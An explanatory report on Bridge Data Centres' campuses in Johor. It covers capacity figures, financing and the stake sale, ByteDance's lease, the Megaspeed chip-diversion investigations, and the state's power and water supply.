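# Bridge Data Centres in Johor and ByteDance's use of Malaysian data centres

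## What is Bridge Data Centres, and what has it built in Johor?

Bridge Data Centres (BDC) is a Singapore-based company that builds and runs large data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and India. Bain Capital, an American private-equity firm, owns it. BDC's biggest sites are in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The first opened in October 2022 with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as its main customer. US rules restrict Chinese companies' access to the most advanced American AI chips, so US officials are now interested in who rents computing space in Johor, as are the Malaysian officials who have to find the land, electricity and water.

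### What a megawatt figure measures

Operators describe data centres by electrical power, in megawatts (MW), because power limits how many computers a building can run. A hyperscale campus is a group of large data-centre buildings on one site, built for a few very large customers. Chindata, Bridge Data Centres' former Chinese parent company, used "hyperscale" for data centres of roughly 20 MW and up. The anchor tenant is the main customer, whose lease makes a new building worth financing. Under colocation, the landlord rents out space, power and cooling while someone else owns the servers, so a building in Johor and the chips inside it can have different owners.

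Three different quantities get quoted in megawatts, and press coverage often mixes them up.

- **IT load** is the power available to the computers themselves, without cooling and electrical losses.
- **Contracted grid supply** is the maximum power a utility agrees to deliver to the whole site. It has to cover the cooling too, and a company can sign for it years before it needs it.
- **Announced capacity** is whatever the operator plans to offer, which can include buildings nobody has started.

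A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power use divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Bridge Data Centres (2026) put the annual PUE of its first Johor campus below 1.2, so with 100 MW of computers running, the campus would draw less than 120 MW from the grid on average.

### Ownership

Michael Foust and Kris Kumar founded BDC with Bain about ten years ago, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Canada’s La Caisse in talks for stake* (2026). Foust had earlier founded Digital Realty Trust, a large American data-centre landlord, and ran it until 2014. BDC entered Malaysia by buying a business there in November 2017, according to an extract from Chindata's annual report on CapEdge, a website that carries US securities filings.

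In 2019 Bain merged BDC into Chindata, though accounts differ slightly on when Bain acquired BDC. Laforga (2021), in *Chindata's Bridge Data Centres Breaks Ground on 100MW Malaysian Campus*, wrote that Bain first acquired it in May 2019. But according to the annual report, the shareholder that controlled the merged group already controlled BDC's Malaysian arm when it bought Chindata's Chinese business in April 2019. The annual report is the better authority, and it agrees with Reuters that Bain was involved from the start.

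The combined group listed on Nasdaq in October 2020 and raised US$540 million. Bain took it private in 2023 in a deal worth US$3.16 billion, then separated the two businesses again under a new entity, WinTriX. In January 2026 Bain completed the sale of Chindata to a consortium led by Shenzhen Dongyangguang Industry, at a valuation of US$4 billion, and kept BDC. BDC was part of a Chinese data-centre group for most of its time in Johor, but no longer is.

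While it was listed on Nasdaq, Chindata published the capacity of each building, including those in Johor. The last capacity figures it published for Johor date from August 2023, the month it signed the buyout agreement.

### MY06 at Sedenak

BDC broke ground on MY06, its first Johor campus, in November 2021 at a technology park in Sedenak, in the Kulai district. Singapore had barred new data centres since 2019 because of their energy use, which made land just over the border attractive. The original plan was for three buildings on about 40 acres with a combined capacity of 100 MW, which Capacity Media's *Bridge begins on 100MW Johor campus as Chindata releases financials* specified as IT load. Laforga reported that Chindata had promised at least 80 MW of this to an anchor client it did not name.

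BDC and ByteDance opened the first building on 20 October 2022. MIDA's *Bridge Data Centres And Bytedance Celebrate Grand Opening Of The First Phase* (2022), a release from Malaysia's investment promotion agency, gives a site area of 38 acres, a planned total of 110 MW and a construction time of 314 days. In a March 2026 press release, BDC said that MY06 was finished "within eight months". The agency published its figure at the time, and it fits the project's dates. BDC's shorter figure may count only part of the work, but the company does not explain it. Construction was fast by either figure, mainly because of prefabrication. Baxtel's *Bridge DC*, an entry in a commercial data-centre directory, describes close to 400 container-sized modules made in China and assembled on the site.

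The building that opened was the smallest of the three. Chindata Group's *Form 6-K* (2023), filed with the US securities regulator that February, lists 19 MW of IT load for the first building, 42 MW for the second and 43 MW for the third. The total, 104 MW, is close to the public figure of 110 MW. Chindata expected the second building in early 2023 and the third at the end of 2024.

Chindata Group's *Form 6-K* (2023) from August of that year shows the second building in service, the third enlarged to 53 MW, and a new fourth project of 12 MW due from early 2024. This brought MY06 to 126 MW, of which 61 MW was finished. That total is consistent with the 182 MW, built and under construction, that Chindata reported for Malaysia and India in the same filing. The group's other three sites in those countries accounted for 56 MW in the February filing, which leaves 126 MW for MY06.

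On the results call that month, chief financial officer Nick Wang told analysts that the second building was already running at 76% utilisation in its first quarter (Refinitiv, *Q2 2023 Chindata Group Holdings Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). That is about 32 MW in use. The company gave investors no later figure for power in use at MY06 before it left the stock market.

It is much harder to establish what BDC has added since. Baxtel lists four numbered buildings at MY06 plus an "expansion", and attributes to BDC the description of a 15-building campus. Bridge Data Centres' *Malaysia* page also listed 15 buildings at MY06 as of November 2026, with a "total IT capacity" of 508 MW, but did not separate standing buildings from planned ones. It gave no acreage, so it is unclear whether the extra buildings would fit on the original plot, or whether BDC now counts buildings differently.

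The 508 MW figure is probably an ambition. It is four times the August 2023 total, and the same page puts BDC's Malaysian capacity at "over 1.8GW" although the campuses it lists add up to only about 1.03 GW. In March 2026, BDC said it was on track for roughly 2 GW across the region by 2030, a target it would be unlikely to set if it already ran 1.8 GW in Malaysia alone. The third and fourth buildings have probably opened by now, since they had a committed client and delivery dates in 2024, but 61 MW is the most the company's filings show.

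### MY07 at Ulu Tiram

BDC's second Johor campus, MY07, is in Ulu Tiram, a suburb of the state capital, Johor Bahru. No US filing covers it, because the project came after the buyout. In December 2024, *Bain-Backed Bridge Data Centres Signs 400MW Power Deal for New Malaysia Facility* (Caillavet, 2024) reported that BDC had secured 400 MW from the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad, for a campus then under construction. That figure is contracted grid supply, but BDC later described MY07 as a "400MW campus", which a reader could easily take to mean IT load.

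Bridge Data Centres' *Malaysia’s First Data Centre to Apply Effluent Water and Cooling Technologies*, a release from August 2025, described a design for more than 200 MW of IT load over several phases. By November 2026, the company's website listed 374 MW in eight buildings. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the 400 MW power deal. If MY07 ran at a PUE of 1.2, 400 MW would support about 333 MW of IT load. It would support 374 MW only if cooling and losses added no more than 7%. BDC may expect a very efficient site, or more power later, but it has not explained the difference.

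The most detailed account of what has been built is in the directory Baxtel. Its *Bridge DC* entry for the first phase of MY07 describes two buildings in the south of a 68-acre site, which had cooling plant on their roofs by February 2025 and appeared complete by that September. Baxtel classes them as operational. It also reports a second phase under construction to the north during 2025 and 2026, and a cleared plot to the west for the rest of the development.

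BDC was still calling the campus "upcoming" in March 2026. The two descriptions are consistent if BDC meant the whole campus and Baxtel meant only its first phase. BDC also reported that the site's water plant had been running since 2025, which suggests there was some equipment to cool. But a building that looks finished from outside may hold very few servers, and there is no company figure for how much capacity is in service at MY07.

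Baxtel's directory also has a *Bridge* page for Plentong, which covers two adjoining land purchases, one of them a 48-acre plot for RM238.3 million (about US$54 million). This may well be the MY07 land entered twice rather than a third Johor campus, because MY07 is also in the Plentong land district and BDC bought the land in both entries from the same seller, Paragon Globe.

| Site and date | Planned (MW) | Built (MW) | In use (MW) | Source |
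|---|---|---|---|---|
| MY06, October 2022 | 110 | 19 | not disclosed | MIDA; Chindata Group |
| MY06, June 2023 | 126 | 61 | about 32 in the second building; first not disclosed | Chindata Group; Refinitiv |
| MY06, November 2026 | 508 | not disclosed | not disclosed | Bridge Data Centres |
| MY07, December 2024 | 400 (contracted grid supply) | under construction | not disclosed | Caillavet |
| MY07, August 2025 | over 200 | not disclosed | not disclosed | Bridge Data Centres |
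| MY07, November 2026 | 374 | not disclosed | not disclosed | Bridge Data Centres |

### Loans, leases and the stake sale

BDC pays for much of this with borrowed money. In March 2025 it obtained a US$2.8 billion loan for its Malaysian hyperscale sites. In *Kirkland Advises Bain Capital-backed Bridge Data Centres*, its law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, called the loan one of the largest data-centre financings in Asia.

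The size of the loan suggests that construction had gone, or was meant to go, well beyond anything in the 2023 filings, even if some of the money refinanced older debt. Chindata put its average construction cost at about US$3.3 million per MW in 2022. At that rate, the 126 MW known at MY06 would have cost a little over US$400 million. The average comes almost entirely from buildings in China, and a modern AI hall in Malaysia could cost far more. But even at three times that rate, the 126 MW would account for less than half the loan.

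On 12 October 2026, The Business Times' *Bain's Bridge Data Centres seeks to upsize loan to US$6.6 billion* (2026) reported that BDC was in talks with banks to more than double the loan, to US$6.6 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. An earlier plan had aimed for at least US$5 billion. These people said that the larger loan could go to market as early as November, and that a separate loan of up to US$6 billion for a data centre in Thailand had stalled around the time the Thai government suspended construction of 49 data centres. BDC declined to comment on what it called "unverified information or market speculation".

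The banks have reason to be cautious, since some are close to their limits on lending to the sector, but they have not stopped lending in Johor. Two days after that report, Baxtel reported that seven banks had added about US$3.67 billion to the financing of DayOne, another Singapore-based operator building in the state.

Banks want to see a signed tenant before they lend, because the owner of a data centre owes interest even when it is half empty. A building that BDC has designed around one customer's equipment may also be hard to let to another. A long lease makes the rent predictable. Chindata's hyperscale clients typically signed for five to ten years, with irrevocable commitments on price and term, and the company tried to sign them while construction was still under way. By mid-2023, more than 95% of its contracts ran for ten years or longer.

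In September 2022 Chindata had no recorded client interest in the 43 MW third building at MY06. By June 2023 the anchor client had committed to all of it, and Chindata had enlarged the building by 10 MW to meet the demand. Chindata warned its investors that losing one of its few major clients, or a client's failure to pay, could seriously harm its business.

Bain put at least 40% of BDC up for sale earlier in 2026, seeking a valuation of US$5 billion for the company, Reuters reported. On 18 November Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that La Caisse, a Canadian pension fund, was the leading bidder and was in advanced but non-exclusive talks. One source said Bain might sell as much as half its holding. Another said some bidders were considering a valuation of US$4 billion. A 40% stake would bring in US$1.6 billion at that valuation, compared with US$2 billion at Bain's target. It is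 unclear whether either valuation includes BDC's debt, which could change the proceeds considerably.

Even the lower figure, US$4 billion for BDC alone, is more than the US$3.16 billion of Bain's 2023 buyout, which covered the whole of Chindata. Malaysia and India then made up only 19% of the group's capacity, so bidders would be paying largely for growth since the buyout and growth still to come. Anything that might keep the new buildings empty could therefore lower the price, including the US curbs announced on 16 November, two days before the Reuters report.

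Neither transaction is known to have closed. Reuters' sources thought a sale could be signed within weeks, but no signing had been reported by early December 2026. The larger loan was still under discussion in October, and its planned November launch remains unconfirmed.

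## Who uses the capacity, and how much of it is ByteDance's?

BDC and ByteDance made their relationship public at the opening of MY06 in October 2022. The announcement, which MIDA published, named ByteDance System Sdn Bhd as the anchor tenant, with a "long-term investment commitment in the country". It did not give the size, price or length of the lease. Neither company is known to have disclosed any of these since, or to have announced an extension.

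### The ByteDance lease

The best clues to the lease's size come from Chindata's unnamed anchor client, which committed to at least 80 MW in the original plan and later to the whole of the enlarged third building. This client was almost certainly ByteDance, which had that role in the 2022 announcement. Mingtiandi, a property news site, also described ByteDance as historically Chindata's largest tenant. ByteDance's commitments at MY06 in mid-2023 were therefore probably between 80 MW and the full 126 MW.

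That would be at least three-fifths of the campus's planned capacity at the time. ByteDance's share today is much less certain. BDC now lists 882 MW across MY06 and MY07, and 80 to 126 MW would be 9% to 14% of that. But many of the listed buildings may not exist yet, and ByteDance may have leased more since 2023.

ByteDance's share of BDC's revenue is not public either. A figure for Chindata as a whole would not show it, because most of the group's capacity was in China. If the lease runs for ten years or more, as nearly all of Chindata's contracts did, it will last into the 2030s.

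It is also unclear what ByteDance runs at MY06. At the opening, its public-policy director for South-East Asia talked about online services, privacy and security, and did not mention AI. The US first restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips that month. The first building may well have been meant for TikTok and similar services, and ByteDance could have changed the equipment since.

In 2024 Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, announced two larger plans after meeting a TikTok vice president. According to Mingtiandi, ByteDance proposed to invest RM10 billion (about US$2.1 billion) to make Malaysia a regional AI hub, and planned to spend another RM1.5 billion (US$320 million) expanding its data-centre facilities there. It is unclear how much of this ByteDance has spent. The best-documented part of its expansion in Malaysia since then is renting another company's servers,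 which may not count as ByteDance's own investment.

### From the landlord to the user

Several companies can stand between a data centre's owner and the people who use its computers. Under colocation, the data centre's owner rents space to a company that owns the servers. A cloud provider sells access to the servers' computing power to users, who may be in another country. One company can fill more than one of these roles. A neocloud, for example, buys AI chips, places them in data centres and rents out their computing power.

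A lease covers only what the landlord provides, which is up to a set amount of power at a given site for a fixed period. BDC can meter the electricity, but this doesn't show whether it is running ordinary web servers or the newest Nvidia chips, or who is using them. Unusually dense racks with liquid cooling would suggest AI hardware.

Nvidia may not know either. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explained that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies. Individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside servers.

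Internal records from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based neocloud, give a rare view of the whole chain. Reuters reviewed 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest of them.

- **Landlord:** BDC appears with a lease worth US$122 million.
- **Server owner:** Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered thousands of Nvidia servers. It placed some of its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist.
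- **Cloud provider:** Megaspeed sold the computing power.
- **Customer:** Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, appears repeatedly.

Even with these records, Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether Megaspeed obtained any US export licences it needed. Reuters also did not tie Alibaba's contracts to the servers at BDC. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cited a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to another landlord, the Malaysian company YTL.

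### Megaspeed and Zenlayer

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and quickly became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. US officials suspect it of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The suspicion rests partly on an inspection by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes the late 2024 inspection of Megaspeed's Malaysian site, where officials reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running.

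Import records raised a second problem. MEXC's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a repost of an article about a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 chips, between its launch and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. But Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited Megaspeed's data centres.

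Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia's staff had also inspected separate warehouses, but the company declined to say whether the chips stored there accounted for the difference. In mid-December 2025 it said it had identified "substantially" all the products sent to Megaspeed and would visit again.

One possible innocent explanation for the gap is that Megaspeed may have bought chips before it had anywhere to run them. Its records include a May 2025 agreement for 96 MW at a YTL site and a proposed 100 MW facility due for delivery during 2026. Crates stored for a data centre look much the same as those awaiting shipment to China, so inspectors who visit a warehouse can settle the question only if they count the chips and later find them in use.

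BDC's role is described in a Bloomberg report of April 2026, which Free Malaysia Today carried as *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*. In autumn 2025 Nvidia had observed "vast quantities" of Megaspeed's AI servers at BDC's facilities, by far Megaspeed's largest site. In February 2026 BDC told its lenders in a memo that Zenlayer, a cloud provider based in Los Angeles, had taken over all 68.4 MW of the capacity earmarked for Megaspeed, according to unnamed people familiar with the memo.

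The memo gave no reason for the switch. BDC, Bain and Zenlayer declined to comment, and Megaspeed did not respond. Free Malaysia Today places the capacity in Malaysia without naming the campus, so the 68.4 MW cannot be assigned to MY06 or MY07.

Megaspeed may have used less than the 68.4 MW. Its YTL agreement was worth US$897 million for 96 MW over seven years, or about US$1.3 million per megawatt per year. At that price, the US$122 million BDC lease would cover 68.4 MW for only about 16 months, or about 13 MW for seven years. There may have been other leases or a much lower price, but BDC may also have reserved most of the 68.4 MW for later growth.

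It is unclear what happened to the servers that Nvidia saw. Zenlayer could have taken them over, or Megaspeed could have moved, stored or sold them. Nvidia declined to say whether it knew about the change of tenant or had visited the site in recent months. The final users after the switch are also unknown, because Zenlayer, like Megaspeed, is a cloud provider, and its customers at BDC are not public.

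Investigations widened in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) cited a New York Times report of a continuing criminal investigation by the US Justice Department. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that Malaysia had begun examining whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported AI hardware, and that Megaspeed would audit its inventory of restricted chips.

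Later that month, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed's founder (carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced banned Nvidia chips reportedly in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. This makes diversion through Malaysia more plausible in general, but no known evidence connects the Shanghai equipment to BDC.

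On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. They now need a licence for any item covered by US export rules, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. The seven include Speedmatrix and Apex, the Alibaba company in Megaspeed's records. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any diversion occurred.

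BDC had replaced Megaspeed nine months earlier, which left it better placed than some competitors. DayOne, which also builds in Johor, still had an 18 MW contract with Speedmatrix when the listing came out. It told lenders it would end the relationship within 90 days, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Faisal (2026), *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*.

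Some of BDC's lenders still want more protection. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays another Bloomberg report that Citigroup and JPMorgan had added wording on export controls and the Entity List to BDC's proposed loan. A breach could allow the banks to declare a default, which would give BDC a direct financial reason to find out what its tenants install and whom they serve. The terms could still change, and about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their own terms.

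### Aolani and the chips behind a megawatt

ByteDance's best-documented access to advanced chips in Malaysia is through Aolani Cloud, a neocloud that investors set up in late 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani on plans for about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with a total of about 36,000 B200 chips. The report, summarised in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, put the likely hardware cost above US$2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted the computing power for AI research outside China and for its customers worldwide.

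Aolani had been leasing servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. It said it followed all export rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them. Nvidia said the rules allowed companies to build and operate clouds outside restricted countries "by design".

At the time of the report, most of the Blackwell cluster was still a plan. An Aolani spokesman said the company was operating about US$100 million of hardware, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia*. Megaspeed's largest H100 order averaged about US$245,000 per server. At that price, US$100 million would buy roughly 400 servers, or about 3,300 chips at the usual eight per server. The planned cluster would have more than ten times as many chips, of a newer and faster type.

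Aolani has since begun working with Blackwell systems. *Aolani & Rafay deploy NVIDIA DSX OS on GB200 NVL72* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Aolani and the software company Rafay were deploying Nvidia's operating software on GB200 NVL72 hardware. It is unclear how many of the 500 systems Aolani has installed, where they are, or whether the hardware in the Rafay project serves ByteDance. The US curbs of 16 November target this kind of rental, so Aolani may never complete the cluster as planned.

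The reported numbers do make it possible to convert megawatts into chips. Dividing 36,000 chips by 500 systems gives 72 per system, which matches the NVL72, a rack-sized machine with 72 Blackwell chips. A reasonable assumption is that each rack draws about 130 kilowatts (kW), although the true figure depends on the configuration and the workload. The calculation is then:

- 500 racks × 130 kW = 65 MW of IT load
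- 130 kW ÷ 72 chips = about 1.8 kW per chip, including its share of the rack's other electronics

No report places the Aolani cluster at BDC. The cluster's 65 MW is equivalent to 59% of the 110 MW that BDC and ByteDance announced for the whole of MY06, and more than three times the 19 MW of the site's first building.

By the same ratio, Megaspeed's 68.4 MW at BDC could power roughly 38,000 Blackwell chips. Older chips need less electricity, but even at half the power per chip, Megaspeed could have run only about 76,000 there. It imported 136,000, so the rest must have been at other sites, in storage or somewhere unknown.

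The 80 to 126 MW in ByteDance's own lease could power about 44,000 to 70,000 Blackwell chips. That is the most the electricity could support, and there is no evidence that ByteDance has anywhere near that many at MY06. Chindata planned those buildings before Blackwell existed, and the halls might need new cooling and wiring for such dense racks.

The conversion from megawatts to racks will also change with each generation of chips. *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Nvidia's latest design supports racks of up to 250 kW. At that density, 65 MW would supply only 260 racks, though each could do far more computing.

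### Other landlords and other tenants

ByteDance does not depend on BDC for space in the region. Faisal noted that it is also DayOne's biggest customer. DayOne has about 2.3 GW of contracted bookings across several countries. ByteDance's share of those bookings is not public, but even a tenth would be 230 MW, well above its known commitments at MY06.

BDC, in turn, is trying to depend less on ByteDance. A person with knowledge of the stake sale told Reuters in November 2026 that BDC had signed new contracts with global technology companies to diversify its customer base, according to The Straits Times. The person did not name the companies or say how many megawatts they had taken.

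## Can Johor supply the power and water?

Johor appears to have enough electricity and treated water for the data centres now running, but developers want to build several times as many. Much of that demand spilled over from Singapore while it halted new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Johor offered nearby land, much cheaper electricity and a connection to the grid of the national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB). *Southeast Asia is planning four times the data centre capacity it runs* (Stan, 2026) reports that industrial users in Malaysia paid US$0.06 to US$0.09 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in 2025, compared with US$0.21 to US$0.24 in Singapore.

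### Running, under construction and planned

Johor had 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021. By August 2026 it had a live IT load of 1,110 MW, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank cited in *Johor’s data centre boom brings pylons, noise and property worries* (Mustaffa, 2026). In the Asia-Pacific region, only Tokyo and Singapore had more.

JLL, another property consultancy, estimated in July 2026 that projects planned and under construction would take Johor to 7,000 MW, eight times its current level. The estimate appears in *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. It implies that about 875 MW is running now, so the two consultancies probably count capacity differently. The 882 MW that BDC lists for its two Johor campuses would be about 13% of the 7,000 MW.

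Stan estimated that far less, roughly 700 MW, was under construction in November 2025, with another 3.3 GW planned or announced. By mid-2025 the state had approved 42 of more than 50 applications, according to W.Media's *Bridge Data Centres, DayOne in water deals with Johor utilities* (2025). In November 2026 the head of the state investment agency told Mustaffa that 65 projects were "in various stages of approval", so it is unclear how many had full permission.

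### What BDC's power deal guarantees

The agreement BDC signed with TNB in late 2024 reserves 400 MW for MY07. The text is not public, so the price, the delivery timetable and BDC's rights in a power shortage are unknown.

The deal also includes renewable electricity under the Corporate Renewable Energy Supply Scheme (CRESS), which Malaysia launched in September 2024. CRESS lets a company buy electricity from a renewable generator and receive it over TNB's grid. The campus still draws the same mix of power as its neighbours, but the generator supplies the grid with electricity that the contract assigns to the buyer.

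BDC's renewable commitment was weaker than some descriptions suggest. EqualOcean reported that BDC and TNB had signed a "Head of Terms", an outline for a later contract. But BDC's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2024* (2025) lists a signed "400 MW Renewables Electricity Supply Agreement". Analysts quoted in The Star's *CRESS green energy commitments reach 1.3GW* (2025) also counted the full 400 MW as green supply.

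BDC's competitor DayOne (2026) announced full CRESS contracts in June 2026, covering about 1.5 GW of peak solar capacity and 2.2 GWh of batteries. It said it was among the first companies to move from intent to a full contract. BDC does not appear to have announced equivalent contracts.

Solar panels in Malaysia produce perhaps 17% of their rated output averaged over the year. Even a firm contract for 400 MW of panels would therefore supply only about a sixth of the electricity that the 400 MW MY07 campus could use at full load.

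Webull's *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*, citing RHB Research, reported that all data centres have a "take-or-pay" arrangement with TNB for their first five years. They pay for an agreed amount of power even if they don't use it all, which lets TNB recover what it spends on the connection. If US chip rules left halls at MY07 empty, BDC could owe money to TNB as well as to its banks.

At the 2025 industrial rates, using 400 MW all year would cost about US$210 million to US$315 million. BDC's actual rate is not public, and large data centres may pay a different tariff from other industrial users. At the same rates, MY06's 110 MW would cost US$58 million to US$87 million a year, compared with at least US$200 million in Singapore.

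### Generation or transmission?

A year has 8,760 hours, so the two campuses at full load would use:

- **MY06:** 110 MW × 8,760 hours = 0.96 terawatt-hours (TWh)
- **MY07:** 400 MW × 8,760 hours = 3.5 TWh

Demand on TNB's grid reached a record 21.5 GW on 23 April 2026, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. A full year at that peak would use 188 TWh. Real consumption is lower, so MY06 would use at least 0.5% of the electricity on TNB's grid and MY07 at least 1.9%.

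Actual use has been much lower than these full-load figures. BDC reported using 236,372 megawatt-hours across all its operations in 2024, an average of 27 MW. This is hard to reconcile with Chindata's 76% utilisation figure, which implies that a single MY06 building was using roughly 32 MW in mid-2023. Chindata may have counted the capacity its clients had taken up rather than the power they drew, or BDC's total may leave out some of its customers' electricity.

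Data centres nationally also draw much less power than their maximum demand. The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026) reported that TNB's 36 completed data-centre projects had a maximum demand of 4.5 GW but drew only 1.05 GW in the first quarter of 2026. Their use had still more than doubled in a year. Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* reported that another 23 projects, with a maximum demand of 3.8 GW, were under construction. Together the 59 projects could draw 8.3 GW, or 39% of the record peak. At the completed projects' current share of maximum demand, they would draw about 1.9 GW, but that share should rise as tenants install more equipment.

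Transmission looks like the tighter limit in Johor for now. TNB met its record peak while data-centre demand was doubling, but lines and substations have to reach particular sites. The head of the investment agency told Mustaffa that utilities had brought forward upgrades planned for 2030 or 2035. The Straits Times used maps and satellite images to identify more than 200 transmission towers around Iskandar Puteri, a city in southern Johor. About a fifth appeared to have been built since late 2025, but the newspaper could not tell how many of the towers served data centres.

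Power generation could become the limit later if the data centres use most of the electricity they have reserved. New power stations take years to build. In the first quarter of 2026, electricity consumption in Peninsular Malaysia was already 7% higher than a year earlier, and gas use for power generation was 17.8% higher.

BDC told Reuters that solar supplies more than half the power at its Johor operations, but its chief executive, Eric Fan, made that claim about only one of its main Malaysian campuses in Energy Digital (2026). Panels covering all 38 acres of the original MY06 plot would average only about 5 MW, so BDC must be relying mainly on solar power generated elsewhere, or on certificates for it. According to W.Media's *How Bridge Data Centres builds on ESG to shape the future* (2025), BDC takes part in green-certificate markets.

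### How cooling trades water for electricity

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. There are several ways to do this:

- **Evaporative cooling** lets some water evaporate, which carries heat away. It is the main way existing data centres consume water, according to S&P Global's *Beneath the surface*.
- **Closed-loop cooling** circulates the same liquid between the servers and a heat exchanger. If fans and chillers then release the heat into dry air, the site loses little water but uses more electricity.
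- **Immersion cooling** puts servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. The liquid takes heat from the chips very efficiently, but the heat still has to leave the building, and an operator may use evaporation for that last step.

Arup's *Data centre futures* explains that adding water makes outdoor cooling equipment more efficient in certain weather. A company can therefore advertise closed-loop or immersion cooling and still use a lot of water outside the server hall.

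More efficient cooling could save a lot of power. Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Benchmarks and standards for sustainable DCs* (2026) gives a PUE of 1.5 to 2.0 for air-cooled chillers and 1.2 to 1.5 for water-cooled ones. At those ratios, 100 MW of computers needs another 50 to 100 MW with air cooling, or 20 to 50 MW with water cooling. Immersion cooling lowers the PUE to below 1.1, but the equipment costs US$6 million to US$7 million per MW, compared with US$2 million to US$4 million for water-cooled chillers.

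BDC's chief executive said it was introducing immersion cooling "at scale", according to BizClik Media's *Bridge Data Centres Report*, but the company has not said how much of MY06 uses it. Energy Digital reported that BDC had a water usage effectiveness of 1.6 but gave no unit. The standard unit is litres per kWh of electricity used by the computers. That figure and a PUE below 1.2 suggest that BDC relies heavily on evaporative cooling.

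At that rate, MY06 would use about 4.2 million litres a day with 110 MW of computers running (110,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.6 litres). With the 61 MW that Chindata had finished by mid-2023, it would use at most 2.3 million litres a day. MY06's own rate may differ from the company-wide rate.

A comparison from Malaysia's central bank, cited by AsiaOne, supports the estimate. The bank said a 50 MW data centre uses as much water a day as 2,200 households. At BDC's rate, 50 MW would need 1.9 million litres a day. Divided among 2,200 households, that is about 870 litres each, which is plausible for a family of four.

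### Reclaimed water at Ulu Tiram

BDC's reclaimed-water plant serves MY07, and there is no public sign of a similar supply for MY06. The plant takes treated wastewater from a sewage works in Johor Bahru and cleans it with membranes and reverse osmosis until it is pure enough for cooling. Johor Special Water, a state-linked company, oversees delivery.

The planned supply of reclaimed water is four million litres a day, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johor unveils first large-scale water reclamation plant for data centres* (2025). The Sun's *IWK and JSW partner to supply reclaimed water for Johor data centres* gives 12 million litres a day for plants run by BDC and another operator, Computility, but specifies only four million for Ulu Tiram.

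W.Media reported that the plant had been producing water since 9 June 2025. In a release dated 2 September, Bridge Data Centres (BDC) said the plant was still in final commissioning and expected full operation by the fourth quarter. A company release carried by Malay Mail (2026) in January listed the plant's launch among BDC's 2025 achievements but gave no completion date. The Star's *Johor data centres turn to recycled water* (2026) reported from Ulu Tiram that the use of recycled water was spreading by July 2026.

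The plant is probably too small for the finished campus. At 1.6 litres per kWh, four million litres a day would cool about 104 MW of computers, and less in practice because reverse osmosis discards some of the water. Since BDC plans more than 200 MW at MY07, the campus will need more reclaimed water, another source or a design that evaporates less.

Other operators also want alternatives to drinking water. By June 2025 they had asked Johor Special Water for 136 million litres a day, 34 times the supply planned for BDC's plant. The options include untreated river water and desalinated seawater. *Johor kaji pusat data guna air terawat daripada sungai tercemar* (Mohd Ali, 2026) reported that the state was studying whether data centres could use treated water from polluted rivers.

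### What the state allows

In April 2024 Johor set up a committee of 20 agencies to review proposed data centres before developers can seek planning permission. The committee examines each project's water and power needs, whether local utilities can meet them, and how efficient the project's cooling is. Developers must show where a new project's electricity will come from, and renewable power is increasingly a condition of approval.

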